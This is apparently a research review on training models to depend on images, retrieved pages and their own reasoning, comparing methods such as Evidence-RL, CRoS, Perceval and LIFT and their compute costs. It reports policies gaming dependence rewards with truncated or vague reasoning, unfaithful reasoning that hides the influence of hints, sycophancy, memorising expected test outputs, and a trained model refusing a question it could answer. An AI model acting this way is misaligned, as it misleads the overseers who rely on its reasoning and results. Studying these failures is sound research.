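Suppose that hiding the three comparison regions lowers the log-probability by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, for an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A fully correct answer earns 1.04 if hiding the evidence region lowers the log-probability by 0.5, 0.50 if the drop is 0.4, and −0.04 if it is 0.3. A small change in one measurement can therefore determine nearly all of the credit, and three regions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

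The signal is real but noisy. In a model that had not had this training, hiding the labelled object had a larger effect than hiding other regions for 63.4% of counting questions, compared with 40.4% with a blank image. When the researchers hid a random object instead of the labelled one, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, so the score depends on what is hidden.

The method hides a region by replacing its internal representation with the average of the neighbouring ones. The rationale is that a region carries both context shared with its surroundings and specific evidence, so setting the representation to zero removes both, while using the average removes mostly the evidence. Averages were modestly better at separating relevant from irrelevant regions, with an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.641 for zeros and 0.629 for noise.

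Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose for all four base models, by 1.3 to 11.3 points. In the most controlled comparison, several methods were used to train the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same data. *Evidence-RL* reached 73.8%, compared with 61.2% for outcome rewards alone and 41.1% for PAPO. In this comparison, PAPO's policy fell into repetitive loops and reached its 24,000-token limit on 58% of attempts.

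That 12.6-point lead over outcome rewards probably overstates the benefit. The untrained 9B model scored 47.2% on a hallucination test where an older 3B model from the same family scored 65.4%, and training it on outcome rewards cut its score on a university-level exam from 66.2% to 36.0%. These scores suggest that the model had trouble finishing or formatting its answers, a problem *Evidence-RL* may have fixed. The 1.3-point gain came from an 8B model with stronger starting scores.

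FREAK, a benchmark of images that contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle or glasses with one arm, provides better evidence of dependence. The 7B model's score rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, while PAPO scored 12.8%. But SophiaVL-R1, trained from the same base model with a reward model that judges the reasoning without hiding anything, scored 24.2%. The two models had different training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the intervention added.

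### Side effects of the region test

The researchers also tried scoring the whole written reasoning instead of just the final answer. The policy then cut its reasoning on counting questions to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds/2". The score was an average per token, so dropping words with little connection to the image raised it. This version earned a higher training reward than the standard one, but its average accuracy gain was slightly smaller, at 10.6 points compared with 11.3.

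Even the standard score can favour poor reasoning. When asked how many coloured elements on a fruit sticker were not blue, three attempts all answered 2. The one with the highest reward had listed three colours (orange, white and black), which contradicts its answer.

Another side effect of the training is that the model can withhold an answer it probably knows when the image doesn't supply it. Some science questions in the benchmarks come with a blank placeholder image, including one about whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The base model answered correctly, but the trained model replied that it couldn't determine this from the image. *Evidence-RL* presents the refusal as intended behaviour, but it is a worse answer for a user who simply wants to know the weight. The trained model probably still had the knowledge, since accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell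 by just 0.27 points on average.

### Systems that make up for what the tester removed

Hiding evidence can also fail as a test because the system finds a replacement. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that estimates the probability of a finding, such as a collapsed lung, in a chest X-ray. It can call a separate tool, which returns a score for the finding and sometimes a region of the image. The agent then updates its estimate and decides whether to continue. Its training rewarded accurate probabilities and did not use masking.

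The researchers first tested the tool alone. Masking regions human experts had marked lowered its score by 0.133, compared with 0.084 for random regions. Masking the region the tool had chosen lowered the score by exactly 0, because the tool moved to the next-best region and returned nearly the same score.

Huang and colleagues then tested the agent on the 77 cases in which it had acted on evidence, masking the region it had used. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the truth, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the evidence was integral to the agent's decisions.

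The result does not support so strong a conclusion. The paper reports no random-region control for the 77 cases, although random masking had accounted for much of the effect on the tool. The tested version also took its evidence score from a source that the paper elsewhere describes as non-visual, so it is unclear how masking a region changed the outcome. The agent was also not good at diagnosis. For comparison, answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

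The zero is the more instructive finding. It shows only that the tool did not need the region it chose first, and the tool may still have relied on that region when it was visible. The same thing could happen if a tester deleted page 2 and ran a search agent again, because the agent might find the library's opening date on another site. If the tester instead recomputes the probability of the original step without a new run, the agent cannot search again, but it can still use a duplicate already in its context. If the tester does allow a new run, a record of which region or page the system used the second time would show the substitution.

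Rewarding an agent for how much its result changes after an intervention causes a problem in training when the agent can compensate. An agent that recovers from a missing page would earn no reward for dependence, while one that gives up would earn the full reward, even though users want the agent that recovers. A reward based on rerunning the agent would need to count switching to a different source as a response to the intervention, even when the answer stays the same.

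### Checking visual claims without hiding anything

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, use a support check instead. Their PRM, Perceval, takes the image, question and response, checks each claim about the image against the image itself, and lists the exact phrases that are wrong. They trained it on examples that a stronger model had labelled.

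During GRPO training, the tokens in a flagged phrase receive a lower advantage:

new advantage = advantage − 0.1 × |advantage|

In the earlier example, where one of four attempts is right, a flagged phrase gets +1.56 instead of +1.73 in the right attempt and −0.64 instead of −0.58 in a wrong one. Training therefore still reinforces a false claim that accompanies a right answer, though slightly less strongly.

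This mild correction raised the 3B model's accuracy on a test of finding small objects in large pictures from 80.1% to 83.3%, and the 7B model's from 84.3% to 86.4%. The test has 191 images, so the gains amount to about six and four more correct answers. Most other scores also rose, including some in mathematics, where Min and colleagues had not applied Perceval during training. Tripling the penalty lowered the 3B model's score on the object test to 78.5%, which is below its score with ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues attribute this drop to penalising every word in a flagged phrase, including harmless ones.

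To look for reward hacking, the researchers tracked the share of responses that Perceval flagged, which fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that the plateau shows genuine improvement, because a policy learning to fool Perceval would have kept lowering the share. But the share could also level off once the policy had learned all the ways to fool Perceval that it could find, and it would keep falling if the policy kept genuinely improving. It would also fall if the policy made fewer or vaguer claims about the image. Human labels on responses from early and late in training would be a better test. A more convincing reason to expect little hacking is that the penalty is small and the outcome reward still dominates.

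*Evidence-RL* proves that a reward computed from the question and answer alone can't distinguish an answer based on the image from a lucky guess. The proof doesn't rule out Perceval's approach, because Perceval also reads the image. Perceval still can't detect whether the policy used the image to write a particular true claim. Over many images, though, a policy that doesn't use them will make false claims wherever the scene is hard to guess, and Perceval can penalise those. The check is weakest where guesses are usually right, as with the handles on a rolling pin. Adding unusual images to the training data would help there without any masking. Nobody has compared Perceval with PAPO or *Evidence-RL* on the same data.

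### What carries over to text

The comparison regions in *Evidence-RL* have a direct equivalent in text. A tester can compare the effect of removing the cited passage with the effect of removing several uncited passages of similar length, and credit only the extra effect of the cited one. Citations make this easier because they identify what to remove, whereas *Evidence-RL* had to rely on object labels. The comparison would still not solve the problem of duplicates.

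The same ways of gaming the scores should also work with text evidence, because they exploit token probabilities rather than anything specific to images. CIPO, which hides search results from an agent's next turn, also averages its score over tokens, so a policy might raise it by removing connecting words. Unpredictable text could inflate any score that compares probabilities with and without a page. Giving dependence credit only to right answers would limit both methods, but the three-token answers about beds were often right and so would often still earn credit.

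Dependence on evidence is less closely tied to truth when the evidence is a web page than when it is an image. A photograph of a rolling pin determines the correct answer to how many handles the pictured rolling pin has, but a web page about the library on Tarn Street only reports the opening date, and it can be wrong. Training a policy to trust a picture over its expectations is therefore nearly always right for questions about the picture, while training it to trust a page over its memory is right only when the page is more reliable.

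## Training experiments that reward dependence on the written reasoning

A step can also depend on earlier lines in the policy's own reasoning. If the policy writes that the library on Tarn Street opened in 1911, and then that it turned 50 in 1961, the first sentence is the evidence for the second. A tester can delete or change that sentence as easily as a retrieved page. But because the policy wrote it, the policy can learn during training to write lines that score well when a tester alters them. Researchers have measured this gaming more closely for written reasoning than for pages or images.

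### Cutting, corrupting and shuffling the steps

Two of the usual tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the truncation test, the tester cuts the reasoning off partway and asks for the answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing part probably didn't affect it. In the inserted-error test, the tester replaces one sentence with a mistaken version and lets the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model either ignored the sentence or recovered from the mistake.

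In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the altered line.

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on an assistant with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice question sets. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on the easiest science questions, presumably because the model already knew the answers to the science questions. Larger models also tended to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than one with 13 billion parameters.

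Dependence on the written reasoning did not reliably indicate that the reasoning helped. A set of logic questions showed the second-highest dependence, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point. Rewarding dependence could therefore favour reasoning that changes answers without improving them.

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a reordering test, which shuffles the reasoning steps and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Unlike cutting a step or inserting an error, shuffling leaves the content of every step intact.

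### What outcome rewards leave out

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether training models for right answers makes them use their reasoning. They defined two measures and later used them as rewards.

To compute the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), the researchers cut the model's reasoning off at different points and compare the probability of its final answer at each cut with the probability after the full reasoning. They measure the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and average it over the cuts. CIR is low if the answer was already about as likely near the start as at the end.

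To measure the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers remove the stated answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a separate language model. That model works out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. SR tests whether the reasoning contains enough information, but does not test whether the policy used it.

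Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks with GRPO and outcome rewards. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one extreme case, a different model's reasoning on a number puzzle shrank to the placeholder "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

The researchers also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended up low, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason scored 18 points higher. The low scores therefore identified tasks where the written steps were of little use.

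Adding either CIR or SR to the outcome reward raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question. That version rose too, which suggests the policy was adding useful information.

Worked examples were a good alternative. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's reasoning, without its final answers, before outcome training. CIR after outcome training was about 0.4 with 64 examples, compared with 0.05 with none. Accuracy also ended higher in the runs with more examples, at roughly 50–63% compared with about 30%. Showing the model good reasoning helped where outcome rewards alone had not, as it did with the restaurant-price questions in the study by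 Liu's team.

### How policies earned the truncation and error rewards

The CRoS team tested causal rewards more stringently, by checking what the trained policies wrote and how they performed on unfamiliar tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles about people's relationships and on number grids, then tested it on five other kinds of logic puzzle and game. Each causal reward was a bonus added to the outcome reward when the answer was right.

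| Bonus | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 41.8 |
| Truncation, counting changed answers | 350 | 34.2 |
| Truncation, using probabilities (CIR) | 316 | 34.2 |
| Inserted errors, counting changed answers | 754 | 43.0 |
| Shuffled steps (CRoS) | 1,762 | 46.8 |

Both truncation rewards led the policy to write less and include less useful information. A language-model judge rated 52% of the steps as informative after ordinary outcome training, 41% with the reward for changed answers, and 31% with CIR. Only 27% of the reasoning explicitly derived the final answer with the reward for changed answers, and 30% with CIR, compared with 74% for the policy rewarded with shuffled steps.

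The formula for the first truncation reward explains why this increases the reward. The policy answers from the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its steps, and the reward is the share of those answers that differ from its original answer. Suppose a solution reaches the right answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it. The last two cuts leave the answer unchanged, so the reward is at most 0.6. If the policy instead writes a few vague lines and guesses, its guess after every cut may differ from the original, giving the full reward of 1. The policy gets the reward only if its final answer is right, but a lucky guess can then score higher than a careful solution.

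The same incentive also shortens the reasoning, since any text written after the answer is settled lowers the reward. Adding the SR reward to CIR partly counteracted this, raising the average length from 316 to 1,376 tokens. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.2%, which was still below the accuracy of ordinary outcome training.

The inserted-error reward had a different effect. It made the policy less likely to correct itself or try alternatives:

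- The share of reasoning that contained self-correction fell from 18% to 12%. The researchers detected this by searching for words such as "wait" and "actually", which is a rough measure.
- On a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

This reward also counts changed answers, so the policy is rewarded for failing to recover from errors. Suppose a tester changes the library's opening date in the assistant's reasoning from 1911 to 1921. A careful assistant might check page 2 again, notice the mistake and return to 1911, but it would get no reward because its final answer would be unchanged. An assistant that carried 1921 through to the end would get the reward. Exploring several routes can also reduce the reward, because a mistake in one may not affect an answer reached by another.

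The loss of accuracy was less consistent than these changes in behaviour. When the researchers trained only on the number grids, the CIR policy scored 43.4% on unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 39.2% for the policy trained on outcome rewards alone. In the main experiment, the CIR policy scored only two points lower on the kinds of puzzle it had trained on, at 32.5% against 34.5%. This small gap helps to explain why Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who focused mainly on the tasks used in training, found no loss of accuracy with the same measure.

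### Rewarding a particular order

CRoS treats each line of reasoning as a step and shuffles the steps twice. It then computes:

score = log p(answer | original reasoning) − average log p(answer | shuffled reasoning)

Each log-probability is averaged over the answer's tokens. A high score means the answer is more likely when the steps are in their original order. The method skips reasoning with fewer than four steps.

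The researchers rank the right answers in each GRPO group by this score and give them bonuses from −0.3 to +0.3. For example, four right answers would get −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. A right answer earns 1 before the bonus, so even the lowest-ranked one earns far more than a wrong answer. Ranking matters because the raw scores vary widely between questions. The raw score, used at a higher weight, averaged 34.5% accuracy across all difficulty levels, compared with 39.8% for the ranked version and 38.0% for outcome rewards alone.

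CRoS probably improves accuracy slightly, but by less than the main result suggests. Its score of 46.8%, against 41.8% for outcome training, comes from 500 questions. On a larger set of 2,500, the figures were 44.9% and 43.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But CRoS also beat outcome training at the default difficulty with a 12-billion-parameter model (58.4% against 56.4%) and with two other sets of training puzzles.

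A copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning computes every score. As with a frozen score for cited pages, this removes the reward for feigning ignorance, but it measures the original model's reliance on the order of the steps rather than the trained policy's.

Testing the policy itself requires examining its internal values. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced models' internal values at the reasoning tokens with values from a run without reasoning, and compared the effect with that of replacing values at the same number of other tokens. The models could all write plausible steps, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the average influence specific to the reasoning was 0.08 for a small Phi model trained to reason, 0.007 for a larger Phi model, and 0 for one Qwen model. A low value doesn't prove that a model ignored its reasoning, because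 the information may already have moved to other tokens.

The CRoS team argue that changes in content distort their score less than they distort the older tests. They varied where in the reasoning they inserted a sentence that revealed the answer. Depending on its position, the truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the inserted-error score from 0.36 to 0.54, while the CRoS score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. The design of this comparison favours CRoS, because its shuffling moves the sentence to a random place anyway. A truncation score, by contrast, should change when the answer appears early, because the remaining steps then matter less.

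Shuffling also favours reasoning that has to be in a certain order, as calculations usually do, over lists of independent facts. An assistant that gives the library's architect, opening date and number of floors, and then uses all three properly in its answer, can still score close to zero. A policy might also raise its score with phrases such as "the previous number", which make little sense out of order. The CRoS policy did not show the shortening or loss of exploration that the other rewards caused, but the researchers did not test whether it used such phrases to raise its score.

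### Following hints, admitting it, and refusing less

The CRoS team also tested whether policies report what influenced their answers. They took questions that a policy had answered correctly and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. Among the cases where the policy switched to the wrong answer, they counted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

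In one example, the task was to find the next number in a sequence of −1 followed by a row of 1s, and the hint gave 0. The policy trained on outcomes produced a made-up pattern that led to 0. The CRoS policy wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer". Both answers were wrong, but a reader could see from the CRoS policy's reasoning that its answer came from the hint.

| Training | Acknowledged the hint when it changed the answer (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) | Refused questions in the Impossible Test (%) |
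|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Outcome reward | 18.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Truncation, changed answers | 4.8 | 15.4 | 7.0 |
| CIR | 10.7 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| Inserted errors | 16.1 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
| CRoS | 34.0 | 21.8 | 4.0 |

A stricter count, which required the reasoning to name the hint or its source, also favoured CRoS, at 26.0% against 13.3% for outcome training. But CRoS also had the highest rate of sycophancy, or going along with the hint. If both rates describe the same questions, outcome training produced about 11 unacknowledged switches per 100 questions (13.9 × 0.812), while CRoS produced about 14 (21.8 × 0.66). CRoS acknowledged a larger share of its switches, but it switched so much more often that it probably produced more unacknowledged switches too.

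CRoS also made the policy less likely to decline questions that have no known answer. Its refusal rate was lower than with outcome training on all three tests of this kind, including AbstentionBench, where it was 64.9% rather than 68.7%. The researchers suggest that a policy that relies more on its reasoning is also more likely to repeat whatever appears there, including a hinted answer or a guess at an unanswerable question. They think this may be an inherent drawback of rewarding dependence accurately. The bonus also goes only to right answers, so refusals received no reward in training, but this was equally true with the outcome reward.

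Whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint is separate from whether its answer depends on that reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests takes reasoning that doesn't mention the hint and replaces all of it with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning.

A result in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) illustrates the same distinction. When a hint changed the answer, one model acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and another only 54.3%. But hiding the reasoning affected the second model's answers more. The researchers conclude that this measure of dependence is biased. The measure may instead be correct, since a model can rely heavily on reasoning that leaves out the hint.

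A developer could try to reward acknowledgement directly by having a judge read the reasoning. But rewarding reasoning for how it reads can teach a model to conceal what drives its answers, a concern consistent with the earlier monitoring research that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues review.

### A bonus for needing any reasoning at all

A causal reward can also fail without visibly damaging the reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Speaking was the right choice at only about 13% of the moments. Their reward was:

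reward = right decision × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway changes the decision, and 0 if it doesn't. To check whether the bonus worked, Mendi and Bent used a more careful test with a control. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 0.126, which they call the dependence gap, estimates how much the content of the first half kept the decision from changing.

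The gap fell to 0.080 after training with the bonus, and two more runs with the bonus gave 0.110 and 0.063. Three runs that rewarded only correct decisions gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. None of the six runs raised the gap above its starting point. The bonus may have limited a decline caused by training, since the average gap was higher with it, but the runs vary too much to establish this.

The bonus was easy to earn. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so almost every disruption to its reasoning pushed it towards speaking. A policy that correctly stayed silent could earn the bonus because cutting its reasoning made it speak, whatever the missing lines contained. The reward measured whether the model needed some reasoning to be present, and the filler test shows that this is a poor guide to whether the content matters.

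The experiment was not a strong test of a better-designed reward. In the original set-up, all the attempts within a group received the same reward in about 15 out of 16 groups, so GRPO learned nothing from those groups. Mendi and Bent recommend rewarding only the effect that remains after a comparison with filler, but they have not trained a policy that way.

### Fine-tuning on selected reasoning

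Swaroop and colleagues use causal scores to choose training examples instead of rewarding a policy as it learns. When inserting an irrelevant fact makes the original answer less likely, their method, LIFT, fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that followed the insertion. It gives higher-scoring cases more weight and appends the known right answer to them. Because the training examples are fixed, the model can't gradually learn what raises the score, as a policy can in reinforcement learning.

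On school word problems from GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LIFT had an average dependence score of 1.33, compared with 0.58 for a version fine-tuned on final answers. On questions that require combining facts, the scores were 0.45 and 0.09. Scores also rose on a truncation test that LIFT had not used to select examples. The comparison probably overstates LIFT's benefit, because fine-tuning on answers without any reasoning may have taught the other version to rely less on its reasoning steps.

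Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but in their results a Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%. The two Qwen models stayed within about four points of the comparison models on every test. Removing the right answers from the training data had a much larger effect. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's dependence score on GSM8K from 1.33 to 3.14 but cut its accuracy from 86.7% to 39.2%.

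That collapse makes sense because LIFT selects continuations in which an irrelevant fact changed the outcome, so a model that imitates them learns to carry a bad step forward. The inserted-error reward encouraged the same behavior. The researchers warn that a model trained with LIFT may appear more faithful than it is and recommend human review where safety matters.

Jia, Benton and Easley change the training update rather than the reward. In their most successful method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. They tested this on arithmetic questions with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary outcome training, a small model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. With the new method, it mentioned the hints more often and answered more questions correctly when the hint was wrong.

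Elsewhere, the main benefit was that the reasoning exposed shortcuts. On a programming task, models still passed the visible tests by storing the expected outputs and still failed most of the hidden tests, but their reasoning now often revealed the plan. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints later followed wrong hints about as often as its ordinarily trained counterpart. Its reasoning showed the hint's influence in about 90% of those cases, while such signs became rarer under ordinary training. The policy cannot inflate a dependence score because the reward does not include one.

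*Drop the Act* (2026) instead filters rewards with a frozen probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal values to detect reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer. Such reasoning fell by 11% to 100% across four subject areas and two model architectures. The method works without altering the text, but it can't establish whether the earlier reasoning was sound.

### From written steps to cited pages

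For an answer to be based on a source, the source has to influence the reasoning, and the reasoning has to influence the answer. CRoS, LIFT and the truncation rewards test only whether the reasoning influences the answer. Suppose an assistant remembers that the library opened in 1911, writes "page 2 gives 1911", and calculates the library's age from that line. The answer depends fully on the written reasoning, but the citation is still post-rationalised because the date came from memory.

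Most of these experiments also used puzzles, arithmetic or code, where the question contains everything needed to answer it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) makes a similar point about rating image quality, where the answer rests on visual evidence and no rating is exactly correct. Even if the reasoning is enough to produce a rating, that doesn't prove the model needed it. The same problem arises when a model summarizes a retrieved page, since it can often read the page directly when it writes its answer.

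The shuffling test does not work well for retrieved pages, because their order usually shouldn't matter. A policy that changed its answer when a tester shuffled them would be worse, not more faithful. To test whether a claim came from a page, the tester has to remove or change the relevant fact, but CRoS was designed to avoid changing the content. IG-Search does have an equivalent of the filler comparison in *Why2Speak*, because it uses random documents as a baseline.

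The most relevant result for cited evidence is that models gamed the truncation and error rewards. A search agent can't make a web page less informative, but it can decide which pages to open and how much to check. Confirming a date on a second page makes the answer less sensitive to removing the first page, just as checking a calculation makes it less sensitive to an inserted error. An agent rewarded for dependence on single pages could therefore learn to stop after one source. This would be harder to notice than the meaningless text that inflated PAPO's image score, because each answer would still look properly cited.

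Rewarding an agent for using web pages might also make it more likely to accept their mistakes. The CRoS policy became more likely to follow wrong hints, which are outside sources placed in the prompt, even though its bonus applied only to right answers. CRoS did not reward reliance on hints, so this result doesn't establish what a reward for using web pages would do. A developer who adds such a reward should still test the agent on pages with plausible mistakes, and count how often it adopts the mistakes as well as how often it cites the pages.

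## What the checks cost and where in training they can sit

A causal check reruns a model on the same attempt with some of the evidence changed. The compute this takes depends on how many steps the developer tests, how many changes each test needs, and whether the policy has to generate new text.

### Counting the extra passes

Suppose a policy in GRPO training writes eight attempts at each question, each 2,000 tokens long with six cited steps. The developer wants three interventions per step: removing the cited page, removing every page that gives the same fact, and removing an unrelated page as a control. Each intervention takes one scoring pass over the finished attempt.

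passes = 8 attempts × 6 steps × 3 interventions = 144

At 2,000 tokens a pass, the model scores 288,000 tokens, 18 times the 16,000 that the policy wrote. Including five retrieved pages of 500 tokens each would raise the total to as much as 648,000, although the developer can avoid some of this computation by reusing the model's calculations for the text that precedes the change.

Testing one randomly chosen step per attempt reduces the check to 24 passes and 48,000 tokens. The average score over many attempts stays the same, but each attempt's reward becomes noisier. GRPO might then favour an attempt only because the test happened to pick its best step. Proof-of-Use reports that training was steadier with two tested steps than with one, which here would mean 48 passes.

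A support check takes much less compute. For the same 48 steps, it processes only each claim and its 500-token page, about 24,000 tokens in all, and it can use a much smaller model than the policy.

Scoring a token also takes less time than generating one, although the arithmetic is about the same. A model generates tokens one at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. When the text already exists, the GPU can process thousands of tokens in parallel and read the weights once for all of them. The gap narrows when the policy generates many attempts at once, because the attempts share each read of the weights.

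Replaying a search doesn't have this advantage. After removing a page, the tester has the policy continue from that point, running new searches and writing a new answer. If each replay rewrites half of an attempt on average, 144 replays generate 144,000 tokens, nine times the original amount. Testing only one step per attempt still adds 24,000 tokens. The replays also have to wait for search results, and the tester has to restore every tool to its earlier state.

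### Overheads in the training studies

Few studies report what their check cost on its own.

| Study | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO, Wang and colleagues | 18.6% more time per training step (3B), 42.0% more (7B) | The check |
| CIPO, Guo and colleagues | 9.2% more time per training step (3B), 4.6% more (7B) | The check |
| Planting test, Khan and Bhuyan | About 10 GPU-hours for 7,625 runs | Control runs for one version of the test |
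| MedAgent-R1, Chen and colleagues | About 8 seconds per query | The whole agent, without the check |

PAPO, which compares the full image with a masked one, raised the time per training step from 360.9 to 428.1 seconds for the 3B model and from 258.5 to 367.1 seconds for the 7B model. The 7B steps were shorter because that model ran on four GPUs instead of two. The extra scoring pass took only 49.7 of the 108.6 seconds added to each 7B step, although Wang and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to it. The rest presumably came largely from the update, which also has to work through the masked calculation because PAPO's term is part of the training objective.

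CIPO avoids that second overhead by computing its score once and treating it as a fixed reward. It needs one extra scoring pass with the search results hidden, and no extra attempts. This added 20.5 seconds to each training step for the 3B model and 19.3 seconds for the 7B model. A larger model should take longer on the same hardware, so these figures are probably approximate. The percentages are low partly because search agents take several turns and wait for results, which already makes every training step long.

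If each additional pass took as long as CIPO's, three passes per attempt would lengthen each training step by about 14% to 28%. Testing all six reasoning steps with three interventions each would lengthen it by 83% to 165%. A single fixed intervention is therefore practical, but checking every reasoning step thoroughly could more than double the training time.

The planting study used 10 GPU-hours, or about 4.7 GPU-seconds per control run, on the older GPUs that Kaggle offers for free. That time includes generating a new answer. An audit of a few hundred questions would need little compute, but a training run would have to repeat the check for thousands of attempts. A developer who used the planting test as a reward could save time by keeping the original sentence and scoring only how likely each citation is at the end of it.

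MedAgent-R1 takes 8 seconds per query to search, reason and write. The entailment model that checks its citations runs only during training, so the 8 seconds don't include that check.

### Replaying only some decisions

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reduces the computation needed for replays by running only some of them and predicting the results of the rest. It applies this method, called calibrated counterfactual replay, to a 7-billion-parameter agent that can search, read a passage, verify a claim or give its final answer.

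The system measures a decision's value by returning to the point just before it and making two attempts. One starts with the agent's chosen action and the other with a permitted alternative, and a frozen copy of the policy finishes both. An attempt scores 1 if the answer is right and the agent lists the complete supporting evidence, and 0 otherwise. The measured value is the difference between the two scores.

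The system draws the alternative independently of the action the agent chose. Otherwise, a poor search could get credit by comparison with an even worse one. Letting the alternative depend on the action lowered the share of fully successful attempts from 36.8% to 35.3% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several linked facts.

A small predictor estimates the value of every decision, and replays correct its mistakes. For a decision that the system replays:

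credit = prediction + (measured difference − prediction) ÷ chance of being replayed

If the method does not replay a decision, the decision's credit is its predicted value. Suppose a search has a true value of 1, the predictor gives it 0.2, and it has a 10% chance of being replayed. With a replay, its credit is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 8.2. Without one, its credit is 0.2. The average is 0.1 × 8.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1, so the method is right on average even though the predictor is far off.

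The system is more likely to replay a decision when its prediction is uncertain, when the result would strongly affect training, or when the replay takes little computation. Every decision has at least a 5% chance of being replayed. On average the system replayed about 14% of decisions, but training still took 2.03 times the computation and 2.23 times the GPU-hours of ordinary outcome training on the same number of original tokens. Running four pairs of continuations per replayed decision took 4.35 times the computation. Based on the study's token counts, replaying every decision once would have generated roughly 5.6 times as many tokens as the original attempts.

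The replays helped more than extra ordinary training. With equal computation, the agent was fully successful on 36.8% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent trained without replays. It is less certain that choosing carefully which decisions to replay helps. At the largest amount of computation compared, choosing decisions with equal probability reached 39.5%, compared with 36.8% for the careful method, though results varied by more than three percentage points between training runs.

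Sampling brings savings but makes training noisier. The 1% of decisions with the largest corrections carried 26% of the total weight in the update. Wrong scores do more damage, because the formula treats every replay as correct. With 20% of the checker's training labels flipped, success on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%. The method also requires the tools to return to exactly the same state. This worked in nearly 40,000 test restorations with a local search service, but a developer can't restore the live web to an earlier state.

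These replays compare actions and don't remove evidence, so they show whether a search helped but not whether the agent relied on a particular page. But the same correction could be applied to removal tests. In the example with 48 cited steps, testing 14% of them and using a predictor to score the rest would take about 20 scoring passes instead of 144.

### Running the interventions in advance

A developer can also run the interventions once, store the results as labels, and train a model to predict them. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, produced such labels for questions about images:

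1. A segmentation model divides the image into objects, about seven per image.
2. An image generator repaints one object at a time, following instructions meant to make the correct answer false.
3. A vision-language model acting as judge answers the question several times, which shows how much less often it gives the correct answer after each change.
4. The search keeps the object with the largest effect and repeats until no remaining object lowers the judge's support for the correct answer.
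5. A second judge repeats the search. The label is the area that both judges selected, provided that repainting it changes both of their answers.

This produced 2,019 usable labels from 5,000 examples. With seven objects and two judges, the first round alone would need about 70,000 judgements, or about 35 per label. That is a lot of work, but later training runs can reuse the labels without repeating the interventions.

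Jojic and colleagues used the labels in three existing training methods. One, Visual CoT, trains a model to predict the relevant region from the image and question and then crop to it, so the model learns to estimate in one pass what the interventions had measured. The other two train a model to direct its attention to the region or to reconstruct it internally. Across the three methods, theirs were the only automatic labels that consistently improved on training with answers alone. The alternatives were boxes from models that pointed out what looked relevant.

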